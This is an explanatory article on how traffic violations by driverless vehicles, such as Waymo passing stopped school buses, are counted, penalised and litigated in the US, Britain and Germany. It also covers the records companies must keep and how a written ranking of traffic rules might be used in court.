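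The increase is far too large to be chance, but the fleet was growing at the same time. Without the number of miles or stops in the city, nobody can tell whether each car parks better or worse than before. It is also hard to compare the cars with human taxi drivers, who can drive off when they see a parking officer coming.

Since January 2025, about a quarter of the tickets have been for using spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. One address near Pier 39 accounted for 577 tickets, or 7%. Correcting the map at that address might prevent more violations than a general improvement to the software.

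Parking tickets don't show whether a vehicle obeys red lights or right-of-way rules. From 1 July 2026, California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) allows police to issue the manufacturer a notice for a moving violation. Maxwell reports that the manufacturer must pass the notice on to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer requests a priority review. The DMV had proposed such notices as one of several measures to replace its reports on disengagements, which occur when a test vehicle stops driving itself.

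The department does not appear to have published a count of the notices by early December. A count would include only the violations that an officer saw and chose to report, so a company could receive more notices just because police watched its cars more closely.

The investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software has a similar limit. In October 2025, NHTSA began examining about 2.9 million cars with Full Self-Driving. The agency listed 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Some cars drove through red lights, and others entered oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on red. By December the agency had counted about 80 violations.

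Several of the red-light reports came from one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla told NHTSA that it had dealt with the problem there. As with the parking tickets, a cluster in one place suggests a local cause that an overall rate would not show. NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had enough warning to intervene, which is not an issue for vehicles with no one in the driver's seat.

Tesla's customers had driven roughly six billion miles with the system by then, so 58 reports come to about one per 100 million miles. The true rate of violations is surely far higher, because an owner whose car runs a red light at an empty junction has little reason to tell a regulator.

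### From a count to a rate

The school bus violations show how to turn a count into a rate. Waymo linked 12 citations to its software defect between 25 September and 14 November 2025, a period of 7.3 weeks in which its fleet drove about two million miles a week. That is about 0.8 citations per million miles.

miles driven: 7.3 × 2 million = 14.6 million
rate: 12 / 14.6 = 0.8 citations per million miles

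With only 12 citations, chance has a large effect on the rate. The standard 95% interval for a count of 12 is 6.2 to 21, or 0.4 to 1.4 citations per million miles. The true rate of violations was probably higher, because not every illegal pass leads to a citation.

Miles are also a poor measure of exposure here, since a taxi driving at midnight meets no school buses. The same problem affects the rate of entries into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, so dividing those entries by the fleet's total miles would make the rate look much too low.

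Data from Austin allow a rough comparison with human drivers. Waymo's vehicles illegally passed 24 stopped school buses there in about half a school year, a period in which the district's cameras would normally record some 3,500 illegal passes. Waymo accounted for about 0.7% of these, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.0%. Its taxis broke the rule more often than human drivers if they did less than 0.4% of the city's driving near school buses, and less often if they did more than 1%.

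Waymo had perhaps 200 taxis in Austin at the time. Even if each drove as much as ten private cars, the fleet would have driven only as much as 2,000 private cars, in a city with several hundred thousand. Waymo's vehicles were therefore probably worse than human drivers at obeying this rule, though a count of how often they met a stopped bus could change that conclusion.

### Why few crashes do not prove compliance

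By Waymo's own figures, its driverless taxis had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries by the end of 2025 than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury. The comparison covers more than 100 million miles, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

The school bus violations happened in the same period but barely affected these figures, because Waymo reported no collisions linked to the defect. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, 24 passes would cause 0.024 injuries on average. A fleet could ignore the rule for years before the effect was visible in its crash rate, and parents and legislators would reasonably object long before then.

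Crash rates can also understate how well a vehicle obeys the law, because they include crashes in which it broke no rule. For example, another car may run into a taxi that is waiting lawfully at a red light.

In TrafficSignBench's simulated tests of nine planners, those with fewer collisions nearly always had higher overall pass rates on signs. Part of this link comes from the scoring, since a planner that crashes usually fails the test because it doesn't reach its destination. The link almost disappeared for signs that ban a turn or close a street, which a car can disobey without hitting anything. However, six of the nine planners failed every test of these signs.

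Regulators therefore need separate evidence for each important rule: how often the vehicle had to apply the rule, how often it broke the rule, and how often human drivers broke it in the same places. Much of the equipment for collecting this evidence on school-bus rules is already in place. Cameras on the buses film both robotaxis and private cars, so a school district could count how many of each stopped and how many drove past.

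## Who answers when the vehicle breaks or follows a rule

If a driver passes a stopped school bus, the police can issue a fine, the state can suspend the driver's licence, and an injured child can sue for compensation. When nobody is in the driver's seat, these three responsibilities may fall on different parties. The company that owns the software may receive the fine, the manufacturer holds the permit at risk, and an insurer may pay the compensation.

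Penalties, recalls and compensation also require different proof. A penalty requires proof of a violation but not of harm. A recall requires proof of an unreasonable risk, even if nobody has been hurt and no rule has been broken. Compensation requires proof of harm, and a company may owe it even if its vehicle obeyed every rule.

### California's notice, step by step

Until July 2026, California police could not issue a ticket for a moving violation by a driverless car. Such tickets had to go to a licensed person, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). When a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of officers in San Bruno in 2025, they could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver.

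Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out most of the procedure:

1. An officer sees an alleged violation and records the rule, date, time, place and number plate. The officer must also confirm that the ADS was engaged.
2. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the vehicle's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to the manufacturer and the DMV within 72 hours.
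3. The manufacturer forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The limit is 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving seemed to put somebody in danger.
4. The DMV reviews the incident. It can demand camera footage, sensor data and the steering and braking commands, and can ask about all similar incidents.
5. If the manufacturer cannot correct the behaviour, or the violations continue, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit.

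The notice carries no fine. Under California's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, it also creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing, found it unclear what the DMV could do with a notice.

The regulation does let the DMV restrict or suspend a permit if the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk of injury, which a series of notices could help to prove. The DMV must normally give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if the hazard is imminent, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

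But none of this happens automatically, however many notices a manufacturer receives. In its memo on the notices, the California DMV attaches a sanction only to forwarding one late or not at all. That sanction matters because the police don't have to send the DMV a copy after a traffic stop and, according to the Assembly's paper, have no clear way to check that the manufacturer did. Requiring officers to copy every notice to the DMV would close this gap at little cost.

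Parking tickets do carry fines, because they go to the vehicle's registered owner and don't require a driver. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo's San Francisco tickets from January 2025 to mid-July 2026 cost it $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo therefore pays more in fines when a taxi parks in a tour bus space than when one runs a red light.

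The milder permit restrictions are also new. When Cruise's vehicles blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit, according to the California State Assembly paper. The DMV instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. Since April 2026 it has been able to order a fleet reduction.

### Who takes the driver's place elsewhere

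| Place | Who answers for a moving violation by a driverless vehicle | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California | the manufacturer | notice without a fine, possible action against the permit |
| Texas | the owner of the ADS, as its legal operator | ticket with a fine |
| Florida | the ADS itself is the legal operator | depends on the company behind it |
| Britain, once in force | the authorised company or a licensed operator | regulatory orders, fines, loss of authorisation |
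| Germany | the keeper and the technical supervisor, each for their own duties | fines, loss of the operating permit |

Texas treats the owner of an ADS as the vehicle's operator, but only for assessing compliance with traffic law. Authorities in Austin can therefore cite Waymo for passing stopped school buses. They have issued at least 20 citations, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*.

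The fines are small for a company. Texas law sets a maximum of $2,000 for a second pass within five years, so even at that rate Waymo's 24 passes would cost $48,000. Georgia increased its penalties in 2024, but any fine meant for an individual is likely to be small for a company. Losing permission to operate is a much stronger threat, and a 2025 Texas law requires companies to hold a state authorisation.

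Florida law deems the automated driving system (ADS) to be the vehicle's operator while it is engaged. This establishes that a computer may legally drive, but software cannot pay a fine or appear in court, so any penalty still has to fall on a company.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person who may need to take over from a self-driving vehicle is the "user-in-charge" and has immunity from offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives itself. The immunity ends if the person takes control or fails to do so in time after a proper request. The person also remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A vehicle without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator to oversee it.

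Under the Act, the company that obtains the authorisation must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. If the vehicle commits infractions, the regulator can order changes, impose a financial penalty, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding or falsifying important safety information is a crime.

Most of this is not yet in operation. The Act passed in May 2024, but the immunity depends on an authorisation system planned for the second half of 2027, so a person who lets a car drive itself in Britain today cannot rely on it. The government decided to introduce separate permits for passenger services earlier, with pilots planned from spring 2026, but these mainly replace taxi and bus licensing rules. The insurer's duty to pay, under an Act of 2018, is already in force.

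In Germany, the vehicle's keeper must maintain it and ensure that a technical supervisor is available. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense and decides how it is used, which for a driverless taxi is normally the fleet company. The supervisor must assess the manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and switch off the driving function when necessary, but does not count as its driver.

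German law generally fines the person who committed a moving violation and doesn't automatically fine the vehicle's keeper. If a driverless vehicle runs a red light even though its keeper and supervisor have done everything required of them, there may be nobody to fine. The authorities would then have to act against the vehicle's approval or operating permit.

### How a traffic violation becomes a federal defect

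NHTSA cannot enforce a state's traffic code. Its authority comes from the federal vehicle safety statute, which requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with defects that create an unreasonable risk of accidents. A violation of state law is therefore evidence for a recall, but the agency or the manufacturer has to connect it to such a defect.

NHTSA's school bus inquiry began with a media report of a single pass of a stopped bus. Its opening letter refers to the ADS's "ability to follow traffic safety laws concerning school buses". Waymo's engineers traced repeated passes to the same software logic, which showed that the design was at fault. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, driving past a stopped bus may increase the risk of a collision compared with remaining stationary. That was enough for a safety defect, although nobody had been hit.

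Children cross in front of a school bus because they expect traffic to stop, as the law requires, so a vehicle that drives on is most dangerous to those who rely on the rule.

Many traffic violations are never treated as vehicle defects. San Francisco's parking tickets, for example, have not led to a recall. A vehicle can also be defective without breaking a traffic rule. NHTSA investigated Cruise after its vehicles braked hard for no good reason and other cars rear-ended them. Police usually blame the rear driver in such collisions, but Cruise recalled its software and the agency closed the case in August 2024, according to the California State Assembly paper.

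If a manufacturer refuses to recall a defective vehicle, NHTSA can order a recall, and civil penalties can exceed $100 million for a related series of violations. The agency can also challenge a recall's remedy, and the query into Waymo's school bus update, described in Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), is the first step towards such a challenge.

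A federal recall can also put a state permit at risk. California requires manufacturers to send the DMV a copy of each defect report the day they file it with NHTSA. The DMV may immediately suspend the permit for vehicles under an open recall of their ADS. Waymo's closed-lane recall, which had no remedy at first, appears to cover the entire fleet, according to Rivers. Under this rule, the DMV could probably suspend all of Waymo's California taxis, so the freeway ban is a fairly mild use of its powers.

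Congress could change the division of power between the states and the federal government. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a bill that would set federal duties for dealing with emergency crews and civil penalties for violating them. The Transportation Department has also asked for a voluntary pilot programme with authority to override state laws. The wording of such an override would determine whether it covered ordinary traffic rules, such as the duty to stop for a school bus.

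### Who pays for the harm

An injured person in the United States can usually sue for negligence. They must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the injury through that failure. With a driverless taxi, the claim might concern how the company tested the software, maintained a map or trained its remote staff.

A traffic violation can make negligence easier to prove. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute without an excuse can itself be negligence. The statute must aim to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the claimant. Both conditions are clearly met if a taxi illegally passes a school bus and hits a child, but the owner of a lamp post hit by the same taxi would have a weaker case.

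States apply the doctrine differently. Some treat the violation only as evidence of negligence. In California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it acted as a reasonably careful person who wanted to obey the law would have. Courts also have to decide whether a statute addressed to a "driver" sets the standard for a software company. The Texas definition of an operator doesn't settle this, because it applies only to compliance with traffic law.

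Product liability focuses on the vehicle rather than the company's conduct. A claimant who alleges a design defect commonly has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and a later software update may look like such a design. Federal courts generally do not admit a later repair to prove a defect, but may admit it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denies this. California's courts are more open to such evidence in strict product liability cases.

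Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability directive, makes software a product in its own right. National laws implementing it must apply from 9 December 2026, and they cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older vehicles remain under the previous rules, although a software update that substantially changes a vehicle may bring it under the new ones.

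Under the directive, the injured person doesn't have to prove negligence but must still prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. Three provisions are especially relevant to traffic rules:

- A court must take recalls and other safety interventions into account when it decides whether the product was defective.
- If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
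- The manufacturer stays liable for defects in updates under its control, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

In Germany, an injured person can claim compensation more easily because the keeper is strictly liable for injuries caused by operating the vehicle, whoever was at fault, with few exceptions. For automated driving, this liability is limited to €10 million per accident for death and injury, twice the usual limit. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. After paying a claim, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

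Britain uses a similar order of payment. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured in an accident caused by an insured automated vehicle that was driving itself, and can then claim against whoever was responsible. This rule has been in force since April 2021, but it covers only vehicles the government has formally recognised as automated.

### What verdicts and settlements show so far

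The best-known recent verdict concerns driver assistance. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot drove through a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle and two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a phone. In August 2025 a federal jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish especially blameworthy conduct.

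The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver, whose job was to watch the road. The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be liable even when the driver was plainly careless. We can't infer from it how a jury would divide responsibility for a driverless taxi's crash, because the taxi has no such driver. Shepardson's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* links to a report that Tesla has also settled a lawsuit over a deadly crash involving Full Self-Driving, which is also a driver-assistance system.

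Most cases about automated driving systems have ended in settlements. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with her family, and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reportedly settled with her for $8 million to $12 million. A settlement creates no precedent, so courts have had few chances to decide how traffic law applies to a vehicle without a driver. The legal analysis of the next three cases is therefore less certain than it would be for a human driver.

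### The vehicle breaks a rule to avoid a crash

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 50 km/h, the legal limit, beside a row of parked cars. A child runs out 12 m ahead. The taxi crosses a solid line into the oncoming lane and misses the child, but knocks down a cyclist coming out of a driveway.

The cyclist could sue the company that runs the taxi for negligence and the developer of the ADS, which may be the same company, for a defective product. In Germany the keeper would normally pay regardless of fault, and in Britain the insurer would pay first if the government had recognised the taxi as automated.

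The company's main defence is necessity. American courts can excuse a violation if obeying the statute would have created a greater risk of physical harm, which fits a swerve that saves a child. The British exception for solid lines also requires the manoeuvre to be safe, so the company would have to show the lane reasonably appeared clear. California's regulation requires manufacturers to certify that the ADS is designed to obey the traffic code except when necessary to enhance safety. That exception would help the company defend its permit, but it doesn't decide the cyclist's claim.

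A human driver might also argue that nobody can weigh every option in a sudden emergency. That argument is weaker for a company, because its engineers had months to decide how the planner should respond to a child suddenly appearing between parked cars.

The taxi's speed may decide the case. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², it needs almost 15 m to stop from 50 km/h, but only about 10 m from 40 km/h:

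13.9 × 0.2 + 13.9² / (2 × 8) = 14.9 m
11.1 × 0.2 + 11.1² / (2 × 8) = 9.9 m

At 40 km/h, the taxi would have stopped before reaching the child, without needing to cross the line. The cyclist's lawyer could therefore argue that the company created the emergency by letting the taxi drive too fast past parked cars, even though it kept to the speed limit.

The logs would have to record when the ADS first detected the child, the confidence it assigned to that detection, and what it had detected in the opposite lane and the driveway. They should also include the other trajectories it evaluated, particularly braking in its lane, with the predicted result of each. Video alone would show the swerve but not whether the planner had a safer option.

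### The vehicle keeps the rule and causes harm

Now suppose the opposite lane is empty, but the taxi brakes and does not cross the line. It hits the child at about 24 km/h.

The taxi didn't cross the line, so no officer would issue a notice for crossing it. But in American negligence law, compliance with a traffic rule is generally only a minimum, and a jury can still find that reasonable care required more. The child's lawyer could argue that the taxi should have moved into the empty lane or approached more slowly. Its approach speed could also be a violation, since California's basic speed law can require a speed below the posted limit.

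In a product liability case, the alternative design would be a planner that crosses a solid line when this is the only way to avoid hitting a person. The EU directive gives manufacturers a defence if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. That defence would probably fail where the law already let the vehicle cross the line. The taxi would have stayed in its lane because the company encoded the rule without its exception, not because the law required it.

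The defence is stronger if crossing would have been unlawful, or if the opposite lane was not clearly empty. The company could also argue that a planner that readily leaves its lane would cause more crashes than it prevented. It would need supporting test results, which should predate the accident.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Waymo said its vehicle braked hard and greatly reduced the speed of the impact, according to the Los Angeles Times. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Under German law, a girl of that age would not lose any compensation for running into the road, because children under ten are not responsible for harm they accidentally cause in collisions with motor vehicles.

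In this case, the company has to show from the logs why the taxi did not cross the line. If the planner evaluated crossing and rejected it because of a possible cyclist, that choice may have been defensible. But if an earlier filter had removed every trajectory across the line, the log would not include crossing as an option. The company would then need the version of the filter that was running and the reasons for its design.

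### The vehicle obeys an officer and then collides

Claims Journal reported that a collision of this kind led to Waymo's recall over manual traffic control. The public accounts don't give enough detail to determine who was liable, but two versions of such an accident show which facts would matter.

In the first version, the officer waves the taxi through a red light and it hits a pedestrian. The officer's direction excuses running the light, but not the collision if the taxi could have seen the pedestrian and stopped, because the duty of care remains. The company could argue that the officer shared the blame, but in many American states public officials have immunity for judgements they make on duty, so the pedestrian may be unable to recover anything from the officer.

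In the second case, the officer signals the taxi to stop, a lorry then blocks its view of the officer, and the taxi sets off and hits a car. The company cannot rely on the officer's authority, because the taxi disobeyed the last order it received. The company might argue that the order seemed to have ended, but it would need evidence from before and after the officer disappeared from view. The other driver may share responsibility, for example if they were speeding.

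The company would need a record of each gesture, how the ADS classified it and with what confidence, when the ADS last detected the officer and when it stopped treating the order as in force. If the vehicle requested help, the record should also include the question, the images shown to the agent, the answer and the delay. In the Austin school bus case, the NTSB could identify the agent's wrong answer. A company is normally liable for mistakes its employees make at work, so showing that the agent's mistake caused the accident would not relieve the company of liability.

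### What the law makes companies record

California requires the ADS to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in an unalterable format, and the manufacturer must keep the data for three years. That recording is often too short for disputes over traffic rules. If an officer signaled the vehicle to stop 45 seconds before the crash, the required recording would not include the signal. Sensor data also doesn't necessarily show which rule the planner applied.

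The recorder rule also covers only collisions, so it doesn't require the company to keep the recording if a taxi runs a red light without hitting anything. The DMV can demand data after an officer issues a notice, but by then the company may have deleted some of it. A sensible company would save the data whenever its own monitor detects a violation.

German law requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store data on events such as accidents, near misses, unplanned lane changes and interventions by the technical supervisor. The data include the vehicle's position, speed and the commands it received from outside. Someone injured by the vehicle can request the data needed to pursue a claim.

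Three years can also be too short. In California, an injured adult usually has two years to sue, but for a child the two years generally start at age 18. A nine-year-old could therefore bring a claim almost eleven years after an accident. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence anyway, so it should keep the logs of every injury until the time for a claim has passed. It also needs to keep the software, map and rule set the vehicle was using, because without them an expert may later be unable to reproduce the vehicle's decision.

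Concealing a recording can hurt a company more than what the recording shows. After the dragging accident in San Francisco, California's DMV took away Cruise's permit following claims that the company had paused the video before the dragging began. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. In the Key Largo case, according to press accounts, Tesla said it could not find the crash data, but the claimants' expert recovered it from the car.

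### A written ranking in court

A court can see from a written ranking of the rules what the company meant the vehicle to do when rules conflict. The ranking may show that the taxi crossed the line because protecting a person ranked higher, and that somebody had reviewed this choice long before the accident. A company that can only point to a neural network or a set of weights may find the same manoeuvre much harder to explain. If the log also records which rule the planner broke and which it followed instead, an expert can check whether the vehicle followed the ranking.

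But the ranking also records the risks that the company accepted. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a case about fuel tanks in the Ford Pinto, the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. Evidence that Ford had known of cheap safety improvements and postponed them to save money supported the punitive damages. A ranking that put avoiding a minute's delay above keeping clear of pedestrians could be used as similar evidence.

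In another example, a nuTonomy test, the car accepted a faster impact so that the other driver would be to blame. A claimant's lawyer would present this as a choice to protect the company at the expense of the people in both vehicles. German law prohibits some rankings outright. If a collision threatens human lives whatever the vehicle does, its accident-avoidance system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics such as age.

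Leaving the ranking unwritten gives a manufacturer limited protection. Every planner that chooses between rules has priorities, even if they exist only in cost weights or training data, and an expert may be able to infer them by running the software in test scenes. Regulators already treat wrong priorities as safety defects. The school bus recall concerned a wrong priority, and Waymo named another as a possible cause in its construction-zone report, published by NHTSA. An EU manufacturer that refused to disclose its ranking could also face a presumption that its product was defective.

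A written ranking will therefore probably help a company that chose it carefully and followed it, and hurt one that did not. The company should record the reasons for each disputed priority, the test results behind it and the date of approval, since reasons written after an accident are less convincing. It also has to revise the ranking when incidents show it is wrong. If the logs had shown taxis repeatedly leaving stopped school buses to clear the way for other vehicles, and the company had changed nothing, the same records would have proved that it knew about the problem.
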